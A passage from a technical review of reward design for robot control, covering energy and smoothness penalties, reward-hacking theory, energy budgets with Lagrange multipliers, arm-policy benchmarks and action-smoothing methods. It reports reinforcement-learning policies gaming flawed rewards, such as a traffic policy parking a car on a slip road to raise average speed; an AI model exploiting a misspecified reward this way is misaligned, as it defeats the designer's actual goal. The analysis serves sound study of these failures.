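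The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which real robots don't have. It still suggests that if an effort penalty changes the ranking of policies at all, the penalised reward must rank some pair of policies in the wrong order for the task.

Choosing from a finite set of policies is less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is then always an unhackable proxy with a different ranking, provided the policies do not all behave identically. This fits the earlier observation that a measure needs to meet weaker requirements for comparing a few finished policies than for training. But the theorem does not show that energy or smoothness is such a proxy.

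A hackable proxy may cause no harm in practice, since training may never encounter the policies it misranks. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, an energy penalty that makes a robot slightly slower than it could be does not cause reward hacking if the robot still walks better than it did under the reference policy.

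Small errors in a reward can still have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can reach a goal with reward M only by committing to a long wait elsewhere. If the proxy gives a reward of M/20 per step for staying at an intermediate stage, the agent collects more proxy reward by staying there unless it could spend more than about a twentieth of its time at the goal. Balance is such a stage for walking, and Reda and colleagues' two-legged walker stayed at that stage when the bonus for being upright was large.

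### Experiments with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often such problems occur. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They trained policies on each flawed reward, mostly varying network size, and measured the true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell abruptly once the networks passed a certain size, because the larger networks had learned a different kind of behaviour.

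In the traffic setting, the policy controlled some of the cars on a road, and the true reward favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration.

| Flaw in the traffic reward | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

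The acceleration case is the closest to a smoothness penalty, and by this classification it was harmless. But in another part of the study, one member of the team labelled 7 of 10 policies as problematic for what appears to be the same flaw, a wrong weight in the reward on a road where cars merge. These labels came from comparing the policies with one another, so they can identify poor policies even if the true reward doesn't fall as networks grow.

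Replacing commute time with average speed caused a much clearer failure. Small networks let their car join the motorway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to make room. Average commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

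In Riverraid, the true reward favoured staying alive and moving smoothly, but the proxy reward gave smoothness too little weight. As training on the proxy continued, the true reward first rose and then fell, so a short training run would have made the proxy look sound. Pan and colleagues nevertheless list this flaw as harmless in their overall classification, which mainly concerns network size.

In this case and the acceleration case, the designer penalises rough motion too little, whereas the designer of a robot that stands still to save energy penalises energy use too much. Leaving smoothness out of the reward is also a mistake if the owner wants smooth motion.

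Pan and colleagues also checked whether a proxy is safe to optimise if it correlates with the true reward. For each policy they examined, they computed the correlation over 30 runs, early in training and again when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was negative for only one of the flawed rewards they examined, which replaced commute time with speed, but the true reward also fell in cases where the correlation was positive. A correlation across runs of one policy describes how its good and bad runs differ, and a newly trained policy may behave in ways not seen in those runs.

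*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a similar problem in a policy for a simulated humanoid robot. After Bora removed a penalty on turning the waist, the waist stayed twisted at its 45-degree limit for every step. This faulty policy still did better than a corrected one on the usual statistics, with an average reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and 2.8 per cent of robots falling against 5.3 per cent. Bora's explanation is that if no term in the reward covers a joint, any slight advantage in turning it one way leads the policy to turn it all the way to the limit.

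In another stage of training, the robot was supposed to lift one leg, and the software increased the difficulty whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground, and its hip missed the target angle by about 1.03 radians for about 30 per cent of the motion. Because the hip was one of ten joints, the miss added only about 0.03 radians to the average, and the software raised the difficulty seven times. Averaging smoothness or energy over a long run can hide a brief, violent jolt in the same way.

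A robustness test also gave a false result. Bora started all the simulated robots together and pushed them at the same moment, so every push arrived at the same point in a stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88 per cent of robots, while a push of 2.0 knocked over only 50 per cent. With randomly timed pushes, falls while walking rose steadily from 3 per cent at 0.5 to 47 per cent at 2.0. Testing more robots at once would not have corrected the first result, because they would all have been pushed at the same point in a stride. All these findings come from one training run in simulation, so they show that such faults can happen but not how common they are.

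### The threshold in a weighted sum

The simplest way to combine a task with a measure is to subtract one from the other:

reward = task − w × energy

Suppose a robot can either walk or stand, and its score is its task reward minus w times the energy it uses. Walking earns a task reward of 1 per step and uses 0.4 units of energy, so it scores 1 − 0.4w per step. Standing earns no reward and uses no energy, so it scores 0. Standing therefore scores higher once w exceeds 1/0.4 = 2.5.

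At a weight of 2.4, walking is worth 0.04 per step, and at 2.6 it is worth −0.04. This small change in reward switches the best policy from always walking to never walking. Raising the weight from 0 to 2.4 saves no energy because the best policy is the same walk throughout, so an engineer who raises it in small steps may see no effect until the robot stops walking.

The change can be more gradual if the robot has other gaits. Suppose it can also shuffle, which earns 0.8 and uses 0.2. Walking is then best up to a weight of 1, shuffling from 1 to 4, and standing above 4. With many such gaits, energy falls in small steps as the weight rises, as it did in the Solo12 results of Aractingi and colleagues. But some gaits never maximise a weighted sum, whatever the weight. If the third option is instead a limp that earns 0.6 and uses 0.3, it beats standing only below a weight of 2 and walking only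 above 4, so it is never the best choice.

The threshold is the task reward divided by the energy needed to earn it, so it also depends on the ground. If walking on gravel uses 0.8 units of energy, the threshold falls to 1.25. With an energy weight of 2, the controller then walks on a smooth floor but stands still on gravel. This is one reason Ma and colleagues needed smaller energy weights on rougher terrain.

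### Other ways to combine them

Instead of subtracting an energy penalty from the task reward, a designer can cap energy use and maximise task reward within that limit. The designer can also require a certain task reward and minimise the energy used to achieve it, or multiply the task reward by a factor that shrinks as energy use rises, such as e^(−w × energy). The table applies these rules to the robot that can only walk or stand, assuming it can divide its time between the two.

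| Rule | Best behaviour | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Walk if w is below 2.5, stand if above | The weight w |
| Energy budget of b per step | Walk all the time if b is at least 0.4, otherwise for b/0.4 of the time | The budget b |
| Least energy for a task reward of g per step | Walk for a share g of the time | The required reward g |
| Task × e^(−w × energy) | Walk at every weight | The weight and the form of the factor |

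With an energy budget of 0.3, the robot walks three quarters of the time, but if it has to keep to one gait, it must stand. A budget larger than walking requires doesn't reward the robot for saving the excess. With a budget of 0.5, a walk that uses 0.5 is as good as one that uses 0.4.

To enforce a budget, training algorithms usually turn it back into a penalty and adjust the weight automatically. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form,

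max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where J is the return, J_C the total cost and d its limit. The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it is within it. In the example with a budget of 0.3, λ rises as long as the robot walks. When it passes 2.5, the robot stands, which brings it under budget, and λ falls again. The algorithm has found the threshold by itself, but the policy may keep switching between walking and standing, and the final behaviour could depend on when training stops.

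*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) sets a lower bound on the return and minimises cost subject to it, which puts the multiplier on the task reward instead. In the example, the robot maximises λ × task − energy, so walking scores higher than standing still once λ passes 0.4. Standing still falls short of a required reward of 1, so λ keeps rising until it passes that threshold. Training is then much less likely to end with a robot that stands still. Some algorithms for constrained problems can't use this requirement because they need a starting policy that already meets it, and an untrained robot can't do the task.

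The rule works only if the return measures the task. The simulated humanoid with the large bonus for staying upright could meet a required return of 4,000 by standing still, and the energy term would then favour standing over walking.

In the example, multiplication prevents standing from winning because its task reward is zero, which makes the product zero. But multiplication can still favour a robot that barely moves. At w = 10, walking scores e^(−4), or 0.018, while a slow creep that earns 0.1 and uses 0.01 units scores 0.090. A lower limit on the factor avoids this. The ManiSkill ant's effort factor never falls below 0.8, so a normal walk would always beat the creep, but the limit also leaves little reward for saving energy.

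Multiplying the task reward by a penalty factor also fails if the reward includes a bonus for staying upright. With a bonus of 0.5 per step, standing earns 0.5 at any weight w. At w = 3, walking earns 1.5 × e^(−1.2), or 0.45, so standing is better.

### Energy budgets for walking robots

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied an energy budget to BRUCE, a humanoid robot that is 70 centimetres tall and weighs 4.8 kilograms. They trained its policy with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds Lagrange multipliers to PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. At a commanded speed of 0.1 metres per second, the budget was 60 joules over a 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 watts. A second constraint required the policy to treat the left and right legs alike.

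The comparison policies used ordinary PPO with an energy penalty, with weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Low weights failed to reduce energy use, and high ones caused instability and frequent falls. This resembles the weighted-sum example, although these robots fell instead of standing still. With the budget, averaged over ten training runs, energy use settled near 60 joules and the robots stayed upright for nearly the whole episode. Changing the multiplier's adjustment speed by a factor of 100 made little difference to the final energy use.

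The budget also reduced power use on the physical robot. Over ten runs at about 0.12 metres per second, the average motor power was 1.75 watts with the budget, 3.91 with ordinary PPO and 9.12 with a conventional planning controller. Huang and colleagues selected runs with similar speeds for this comparison, and power varied widely, with standard deviations of about half the average. In a separate simulated test, the budgeted policy withstood pushes about as well as the ordinary one.

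The designer still had to search for the right energy budget. Huang and colleagues tried 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose 60 as the best compromise between energy and stability, with each search taking around four hours. A finer search could find stable policies at about 50. A budget has an advantage over a weight because joules have a physical meaning and an existing policy's energy use shows where to start, which was about 100 joules for their ordinary policy. The budget also has to change with the task, and they raised it to 80 joules for walking at 0.2 metres per second.

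Some constraint methods still need a coefficient set by hand. Huang and colleagues tested one such method, interior-point policy optimisation, and found that a coefficient of 1 let the policy exceed the budget, while a coefficient of 10 kept it within the budget but shortened the episodes.

A budget also limits only what its formula includes. Huang and colleagues used absolute mechanical power, which leaves out the electrical power that motors draw to hold a joint still.

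Designers also have to decide which requirements should be constraints. With the energy budget alone, BRUCE walked unnaturally, so the team added left-right symmetry. When they added three more constraints, on collisions between body parts, foot speed at contact and foot clearance, episodes became much shorter and none of the algorithms met the collision limit. Four-legged robots seem to tolerate more constraints, and Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the robots' larger base of support. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) reports using rewards and constraints together to train several kinds of legged robot to cross difficult terrain, while tuning only one reward coefficient. *LoComposition* (2026) separates the robot's operating limits from the preference for one gait over another, which it expresses with an energy term.

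A fixed budget can also be wrong for part of a route. Lifting the feet only slightly saves energy on a flat floor, but stairs require a higher step. Huang and colleagues suggest relaxing the budget when a camera or terrain classifier detects stairs, but they have not yet tested this.

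## Whether smoother and more efficient policies succeed more often

Two simulated benchmarks for robot arms record task success, smoothness and efficiency for the same policies. These policies were not trained with penalties or budgets to make them smooth or efficient, so the benchmarks can help show whether policies that happen to be smoother and more efficient also complete more tasks. Neither benchmark reports energy, so efficiency here means short paths and short times.

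### Eight tasks for two arms

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) compared six policies that learned from human demonstrations on eight tasks for a two-armed robot, such as lifting a tray, packing a box and turning a valve. The team trained two of them, ACT and Diffusion Policy, separately for each task. The other four are vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands. For these, the team fine-tuned pretrained versions of GR00T N1.6, X-VLA and Pi-0.5 on the demonstrations. Pi-0.5 counts as two policies because the team trained one version in full and another with LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added parameters.

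The measure of smoothness was the average size of the hand's jerk over an episode. These are the results for handing a cube from one hand to the other, from the smoothest policy to the roughest:

| | Success | Average hand jerk (m/s³) | Joint path (radians) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 8% | 4.5 | 8.7 | 941 |
| Pi-0.5 | 40% | 18.1 | 11.2 | 621 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6% | 24.7 | 26.1 | 940 |
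| Pi-0.5 with LoRA | 10% | 27.4 | 27.0 | 900 |
| X-VLA | 0% | 31.0 | 32.0 | 962 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0% | 42.6 | 33.2 | 976 |
| Human demonstrations | 100% | 28.9 | 2.3 | 104 |

Among these policies, smoothness could have been used to rule out two that always failed, but not to pick the most successful one. The two roughest policies never succeeded, while the smoothest, ACT, succeeded a fifth as often as Pi-0.5.

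The other tasks show a similar pattern. ACT had the lowest jerk and the shortest joint path on all eight, but the highest success rate on only one, picking up a book from a table (34 per cent, compared with 22 for Pi-0.5). Pi-0.5 had the highest success rate on the other seven. Some of those leads are too small to be reliable, such as 54 per cent against 48 for packing a box, with a margin of error of about ±14 points.

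A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Across all tasks and their variations, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of about −0.6 between completion time and success, so policies that took longer tended to succeed less often. The table below gives separate correlations for each task, calculated from the team's published averages. A positive number means that the smoother, more direct or quicker policies succeeded more often.

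| Measure | Lowest of the eight tasks | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low hand jerk | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Short joint path | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Short completion time | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Smoother policies tended to succeed more often on every task, although the smoothest policy was rarely the most successful. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the most successful policy on a task had the best score in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures, which also include collisions, dropped objects and coordination between the arms. Success is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy does on the other measures, but it is better than picking one of the six policies at random, which would find the best score in about 17 comparisons.

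### Two policies account for most of the agreement

Six policies are very few for a correlation, and two of them, ACT and Pi-0.5, affect the result far more than the rest. They were usually both smoother and more successful than the other four. Without them, the correlation between low jerk and success is positive on three tasks, negative on two and zero on two. On the eighth task, putting a book on a shelf, the other four policies failed every time, so the correlation is undefined. The weaker policies therefore show no consistent link between smoothness and success.

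The two versions of Pi-0.5 make a cleaner comparison, because they have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained network. On all eight tasks, the fully trained version had lower jerk and a higher success rate than the LoRA version. On the pot-lifting task, its jerk was about half as high (27.7 compared with 53.2) and its success rate was 52 per cent, compared with 8 per cent.

Full training probably let the network copy the demonstrations more accurately, which would both reduce hesitation and corrective movements and make it complete the task more often. An engineer comparing two training runs of one model could reasonably treat lower jerk as a hopeful sign. Lower jerk would be misleading on seven of the eight tasks when comparing Pi-0.5 with ACT, however, because their difference in jerk comes largely from how the networks produce actions.

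It is hard to say which part of the architecture is responsible. One candidate is action chunking, in which a policy plans several actions at once. Each chunk can be a smooth movement even if the robot jolts between chunks. Chunking may help, but it can't explain why Diffusion Policy's jerk was 1.7 to 14 times ACT's, depending on the task, since both used chunks of 16 steps.

The sign of the correlation also depends on how the bad policies fail. In RoboEval they mostly thrashed about. When packing a box, X-VLA moved its hands 9.8 metres on average and made no measurable progress in 58 per cent of episodes, while GR00T moved its hands 4.8 metres and made none in 66 per cent. A human demonstration took 1.3 metres. A benchmark in which bad policies stand still could give the opposite correlation.

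### Time limits and task difficulty

Completion time agrees best with success, but the benchmark's rules create part of that agreement. An episode stops when the robot succeeds, while a failing robot can continue until time runs out. The three policies that never lifted the tray all averaged exactly 1,000 steps, which appears to be the limit. If every success took 300 steps and every failure took 1,000, a policy that succeeded half the time would average 650 steps, and one that succeeded a tenth of the time would average 930. Completion time would then rank the two policies correctly by success rate, even though both are equally fast when they succeed.

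Those three policies took the same number of steps on the tray task, but their completion times were 9.9, 10.5 and 13.3 seconds. The recorded times may therefore include time the computer spent running the network, which doesn't measure how efficient the movement was.

Longer episodes also leave more time to accumulate path length, but they don't explain the whole relationship here, because failing policies also moved more at each step. During the cube handover, GR00T's joints moved about 0.034 radians per step, compared with 0.018 for Pi-0.5, so GR00T's path would have been longer even in an episode of the same length.

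Pooling results from different tasks adds further confusion. Turning a valve requires little movement, so every policy had fairly low jerk on it. GR00T had a jerk of 14.4 on that task and never succeeded, while ACT had a jerk of 15.7 when lifting a pot and succeeded 44 per cent of the time. On a single chart, the smoother policy would be the one that failed, but the difference in jerk has more to do with the tasks than with the policies. Human jerk also varied by task, from 3.6 for the valve to 62.6 for the pot.

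### Why the human demonstrations score badly

People operating the robot with virtual-reality controls had higher jerk than ACT on all eight tasks and higher jerk than Pi-0.5 on six. Across all tasks and policies, the policy was smoother than the human in 26 of 48 comparisons. People still finished sooner than any policy, took shorter paths and dropped hardly any objects.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to smoothing in the way learned policies generate actions, rather than to better control. A person steering a robot remotely makes many small, abrupt corrections, each of which adds jerk. A network could remove these corrections by averaging them. If one operator nudges the hand left and another nudges it right at the same point, a policy that outputs something in between makes neither correction. The resulting movement is smoother, which is fine if the corrections were accidental, but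 the hand may miss its target if they were needed.

Episode length probably matters too, since the measure is an average over the whole episode. The average human handover took 104 steps, with a jerk of 28.9. If the robot had then stood still until step 941, when the average ACT episode ended, its average jerk would have been about 3.2, below ACT's 4.5. The same calculation, which assumes that all steps last equally long, gives the human demonstrations a lower average jerk than ACT on seven of the eight tasks. Performing the handover more slowly would reduce the average even further, because jerk falls with the cube of the duration. The same movement spread over 941 steps would have an average jerk of about 0.04.

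We can't tell from these figures what ACT did in its failed episodes, because an average doesn't distinguish a robot that moves slowly throughout from one that moves normally and then stops. But given these figures, ACT's lower score is weak evidence that it moved the cube more smoothly than a person would. A measure that corrects for duration and speed, such as log dimensionless jerk, would compare them better if it were computed only over the part of the episode in which the robot was working on the task.

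The team calculated the human figures from successful demonstrations only, so the human success rate of 100 per cent does not measure how often the operators succeeded. Failed human attempts may have been rougher or smoother than the successful ones. For the two tasks with books, every human figure has a margin of error of zero, which suggests that the human reference is a single demonstration.

### Five general-purpose policies on 120 tasks

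RoboLab (Yang et al.) tested five policies for a single robot arm on 120 pick-and-place tasks, with ten episodes per task. It measured smoothness by SPARC, where values closer to zero mean smoother motion.

| Policy | Success | SPARC | Average hand speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-0.5 | 28.0% | −8.34 | 5.4 |
| Pi-0-FAST | 15.5% | −9.63 | 4.6 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | −6.87 | 4.3 |
| Pi-0 | 5.0% | −9.49 | 4.2 |
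| PaliGemma | 3.4% | −16.52 | 1.9 |

The rank correlation between smoothness and success is 0.5, but with only five policies, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about 22 per cent of the time. Excluding PaliGemma, which ranked last on both measures, reduces the correlation to zero. The smoothest policy, GR00T, completed about a quarter as many tasks as Pi-0.5.

Ranking the policies by average speed gives the same order as ranking them by success rate, with faster policies succeeding more often. If moving less were a sign of quality, the order would be reversed. But the three policies in the middle differ by only 0.4 centimetres per second, and a low average speed can result from failure, since a robot may hesitate when its policy produces no clear next action. Making PaliGemma's arm move faster would not improve its choice of which object to pick up.

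Comparing task categories within a single policy gives no clearer answer. Yang and colleagues divide their tasks into nine overlapping categories, such as stacking, counting and recognising colours. For Pi-0.5, success tended to be higher in categories with smoother movement (rank correlation 0.63), but for GR00T it tended to be lower (−0.59). GR00T succeeded most often in the counting category, at 18.6 per cent of episodes, although its movement was least smooth there.

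Even Pi-0.5 failed 72 per cent of the time, so these averages mostly describe how policies move when they fail. Newer policies succeed more often. *PARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on the same 120 tasks of 45.3 per cent for a modified Pi-0.5 and 48.8 per cent for a modified Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. Smoothness and success could be related differently among policies that complete about half their tasks.

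The way Puthumanaillam and colleagues improved Pi-0.5 also suggests why smoothness is such a poor guide to success here. During the task, a separate vision-language model uses the scene to generate a short explanation of what is true now, what the robot should do next and what effect that should have. They trained the policy further on existing demonstrations with similar explanations added, and success rose by 17.3 percentage points without any new demonstrations. At least some of the original failures therefore seem to have come from poor decisions about what to do, and not only from poor control of the arm. Yang and colleagues show a robot picking up an orange and putting it in a bin when the instruction concerned a different object, an error that a robot can make while moving perfectly smoothly.

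Yang and colleagues found that ranking four of the policies by simulated success rate gave the same order as RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. They left the comparison of simulated and real movements for later work, so the agreement supports the table's success rates but not its smoothness values.

### Smooth and rough attempts at one task

Comparing episodes of a single task removes differences in task difficulty. It also answers the more practical question of whether someone could use smoothness to find the failures in a folder of recordings.

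In *Motion Smoothness Doesn't Predict Robot Task Success*, an article for the software company Voxel51, Sahota scored the smoothness of 127 simulated attempts at a RoboLab task with a Rubik's cube, 77 of which succeeded. He used a program that combines SPARC, log dimensionless jerk and two other smoothness measures into one score. Lower scores mean smoother motion. The median score was 0.17 for successful attempts and 0.38 for failed ones.

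Smoothness was associated with success, despite the title, which Sahota bases on exceptions. The smoothest episode was a failure, and so was the eighth smoothest, which also passed every other check in the program, including one for unusual recordings. These exceptions are less surprising than they sound, because with 50 failures among 127 episodes, a random ordering would put a failure first 39 per cent of the time. They still show that smoothness alone is not enough to accept a recording as a success.

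The two medians alone don't show how useful the score would be for finding failures. If the scores within each group vary widely, a difference of 0.21 might hardly help. Sahota gives no correlation and doesn't say whether all the episodes came from one policy. If they came from several, the association could arise because better policies are smoother, as with the two versions of Pi-0.5, rather than because a policy's successful attempts are smoother than its failed ones. The episodes are also only 5.4 seconds long, so the program has about four overlapping windows to score in each. The result justifies a proper study, but the analysis was informal and covered only one task.

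Imitation learning depends on the quality of its demonstrations, but roughness alone may be a poor reason to discard a recording before training. The RoboEval demonstrations all succeeded, yet they were often rougher than policies that failed most of the time. A filter that used the jerk of a policy like ACT as its standard would reject good demonstrations. It would be more reasonable to compare recordings of the same task made with the same equipment, but even then the filter could remove the abrupt corrections that show a policy how to recover from a mistake.

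### Making the comparison fair

Starting positions can affect both smoothness and success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five arrangements of the shirt. Both policies always succeeded from three of them and mostly failed from another. An easy arrangement might lead to a short, fluent movement and a well-folded shirt, and a hard one to hesitation and failure. Smoothness and success would then be correlated across episodes even if smoothness had no effect on success from any given starting position.

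The surroundings matter as much. One of these policies succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, then in none of 8 after the team rearranged the laboratory, even though the shirts started in matching positions. A team that tested one policy before the rearrangement and another afterwards could easily mistake the effect of the room for a difference between the policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend matching the starting conditions, alternating between policies in a single session, and not telling the evaluator which policy is running. They also ask researchers to publish the number of runs along with the percentage, and to release recordings so that others can calculate new measures.

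Their smoothness scores covered only successful runs for the energy bar task, and only the movement before contact for the bowl task. This avoids the problem of unequal episodes but leaves out failures. Comparing successful runs can't test whether smoothness predicts success, and runs in which the robot never touched the bowl have no score, which excludes nine runs of one bowl-pushing policy.

A measure designed for the task can be more informative. After watching the energy-bar policies, Kress-Gazit and colleagues suspected that one of them grasped the bar less securely. They had the program check whether the hand was below a certain height whenever the gripper closed quickly, and calculate by how much each run met or broke this condition. The policy with the reliable grasp tended to keep its hand lower than the one that often fumbled. Unlike smoothness, this measure relates directly to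 why the robot failed. But the team chose it after seeing the fault, so they would need new runs to show that it can predict such faults.

The same applies to smoothness. A stronger test would score only the first two seconds of every run, before the robot has succeeded or failed. It would then check whether the score predicts the outcome among runs of the same policy from the same starting position. This would remove the effects of task difficulty, architecture and episode length while keeping the failures in the data.

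## What training for smoothness does to reward

In RoboEval, smoother robot-arm policies tended to succeed more often, but nobody had trained them to be smooth. Training for smoothness changes what a policy learns, and researchers disagree about whether it necessarily lowers the return or does so only when the designer implements it badly.

### Where smoothing can enter training

The simplest way to train for smoothness is to subtract a penalty such as w‖a₍t₎ − a₍t−1₎‖² from the reward at every step. Because reinforcement learning counts future rewards, training can favour one abrupt action now if it prevents ten abrupt actions later.

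A smoothness penalty competes with the other reward terms, so a weight that suits one task may be wrong for another. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, left reward penalties out of their comparison both for this reason and because they think such penalties rarely work well enough. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier findings that these penalties can even increase oscillation when a task rarely gives rewards.

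The jerk penalties of Ahmed and colleagues belong in this group. They tested smooth policies on simulated robots and on a building's heating and ventilation, where the policies switched equipment 60 per cent less often. A building's temperature changes slowly and hardly responds to rapid switching, so a controller should lose little by avoiding it.

Most newer methods leave the reward unchanged and add a term to the policy loss, the quantity that training minimises when it adjusts the policy network. This term penalises differences between the network's outputs for pairs of states. Because the return contains no smoothness penalty, it is easier to see how much smoothing reduced it.

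A designer can also build a limit on sensitivity into the network itself. LipsNet computes its own Jacobian each time the robot acts and uses it to rescale its output. The extra computation slows the controller down.

The last option is to smooth the value function. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future return from taking a given action in a given state. The policy network, or actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates. If the action with the highest estimate changes sharply from one state to the next, the actor learns to change its action sharply too.

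### CAPS and the losses that followed it

Mysore and colleagues called their 2020 method Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness, or CAPS. It adds two terms to the policy loss, which in squared form are

temporal loss: the average of ‖π(s₍t₎) − π(s₍t+1₎)‖²

spatial loss: the average of ‖π(s₍t₎) − π(s̃)‖²

Here s₍t₎ is the state, which the method assumes the policy can observe. The temporal loss penalises different actions in consecutive states. The spatial loss uses an artificial state s̃, made by adding random noise to the real one, and directly reduces the policy's sensitivity to changes in the state. Each loss has its own weight.

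Later methods mostly changed which states to compare or which differences to penalise. L2C2 creates artificial states by shifting each number in the robot's state by a random fraction, between −1 and 1, of that number's change over the next step. A reading that hardly changes therefore stays almost the same.

Grad-CAPS penalises the second difference of the action, so a command that rises steadily costs nothing. According to Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, its loss is the average of

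‖(a₍t+1₎ − 2a₍t₎ + a₍t−1₎) / (tanh(a₍t+1₎ − a₍t−1₎) + ε)‖²

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the action goes from 0 to 0.1 and back to 0, the denominator is only ε, so the penalty is very large.

Kwak and Hwang object that CAPS and L2C2 compare real states with artificial ones that the robot may never reach. Their method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. The actor gets an extra output that predicts its next action, and the loss penalises the gap between that prediction and the action it then chooses. ASAP also includes the Grad-CAPS term, which brings the number of loss weights to three.

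LipsNet++, the successor to LipsNet, filters the observations by frequency. It penalises the Jacobian during training, so the robot no longer has to compute it while acting.

### Smoothing the critic

Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, argue that losses on the actor treat a symptom. A one-dimensional critic shows their reasoning:

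Q(s, a) = m·s·a − ½μa²

The action with the highest value is a* = (m/μ)s, so its sensitivity to the state is m/μ, where m measures how strongly the state changes the critic's relative ratings of actions and μ measures how sharply the rating falls away from its peak. A flatter peak therefore makes the best action more sensitive to small changes of state. When m = 1, for example, lowering μ from 2 to 0.1 raises the sensitivity from 0.5 to 10.

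Their method, PAVE, therefore trains the critic to keep m small without letting μ shrink. The theory requires a curved peak at the best action. Ordinary critics had one in only 14 to 47 per cent of visited states, and PAVE raised this to between 64 and 100 per cent.

Lee and colleagues also point out that an actor smoother than the critic's best action must sometimes choose actions with lower estimated value. In the example, an action that differs from the best by d lowers the estimated value by ½μd². A difference of 0.1 lowers it by 0.01 when μ is 2, but by only 0.0005 when μ is 0.1. So where the peak is flat, the best action jumps most, but ignoring those jumps loses the least estimated value. The critic is only an estimate, so an actor can lose estimated value without losing any real return.

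*DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) reports that PAVE produced smoother policies than ordinary training in 11 of 12 combinations of task and algorithm. PAVE's average return was higher in six combinations and lower in the other six. Each training update took three to five times as long with PAVE.

### Smoother policies with little loss of return

Ahn and colleagues dropped the spatial loss. Their method, CATS, uses only the temporal loss and raises its weight linearly from zero during training. They tested it with two algorithms, PPO and SAC, on five simulated tasks: ant, hopper, walker, swinging up a pendulum and landing a small spacecraft. They trained ten policies for each combination of algorithm and task.

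On average, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63 per cent, with reductions ranging from 7 per cent for the lander to 91 per cent for the ant, both with PPO. The table gives three of the ten combinations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for return. The second number in each cell is the smoothness score, where lower is smoother.

| Training | Ant, PPO | Hopper, PPO | Ant, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
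| Ordinary | 1,411 ± 506; 1.46 | 2,658 ± 685; 1.16 | 3,656 ± 675; 2.29 |
| CAPS | 1,873 ± 469; 1.22 | 2,440 ± 608; 0.47 | 3,482 ± 543; 2.26 |
| L2C2 | 1,262 ± 358; 1.52 | 2,704 ± 545; 1.50 | 2,927 ± 379; 2.28 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,354 ± 348; 1.18 | 3,309 ± 220; 0.58 | 3,609 ± 918; 1.94 |
| ASAP | 2,807 ± 411; 1.11 | 2,780 ± 557; 0.44 | 3,588 ± 790; 1.38 |
| LipsNet++ | 2,297 ± 295; 0.27 | 1,878 ± 642; 0.54 | 4,283 ± 486; 2.26 |
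| CATS | 2,973 ± 140; 0.13 | 3,002 ± 488; 0.22 | 4,251 ± 471; 0.56 |

CATS had a higher average return than ordinary training in all ten combinations, but the intervals overlap in nine of them, so only the gain for the ant with PPO is clear. The results are better evidence that CATS preserved return than that it raised it. Return was preserved partly because of the tuning, in which Ahn and colleagues picked the smoothest setting whose return stayed above the lower end of the ordinary policies' interval. They tuned LipsNet++ by the same rule but left the other methods at settings from an earlier study, which may put those methods at a disadvantage.

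LipsNet++ is the Jacobian penalty from the earlier noise tests, where hoppers trained with it had a lower return than ordinary ones even without noise. Those intervals overlap too, and a difference this large would occur about one time in ten if the method had no effect. The evidence that it lowers return is stronger for the walker and the lander. With PPO, it reduced the walker's return from 3,510 to 2,344 and the lander's from 221 to 135, and neither pair of intervals overlaps. On the pendulum, it lowered the return and made the actions rougher. With SAC, it did not clearly lower the return on any task.

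### Why spatial penalties cost more

These methods ended up at different levels of smoothness, so the table can't show which kind of penalty reduces the return more. Ahn and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison on the hopper and the walker. They varied the strength of the temporal loss alone, the spatial loss alone, and LipsNet++, then compared policies with nearly equal smoothness scores. The returns were similar with moderate smoothing, but the temporal loss preserved much more of the return when smoothing was strong.

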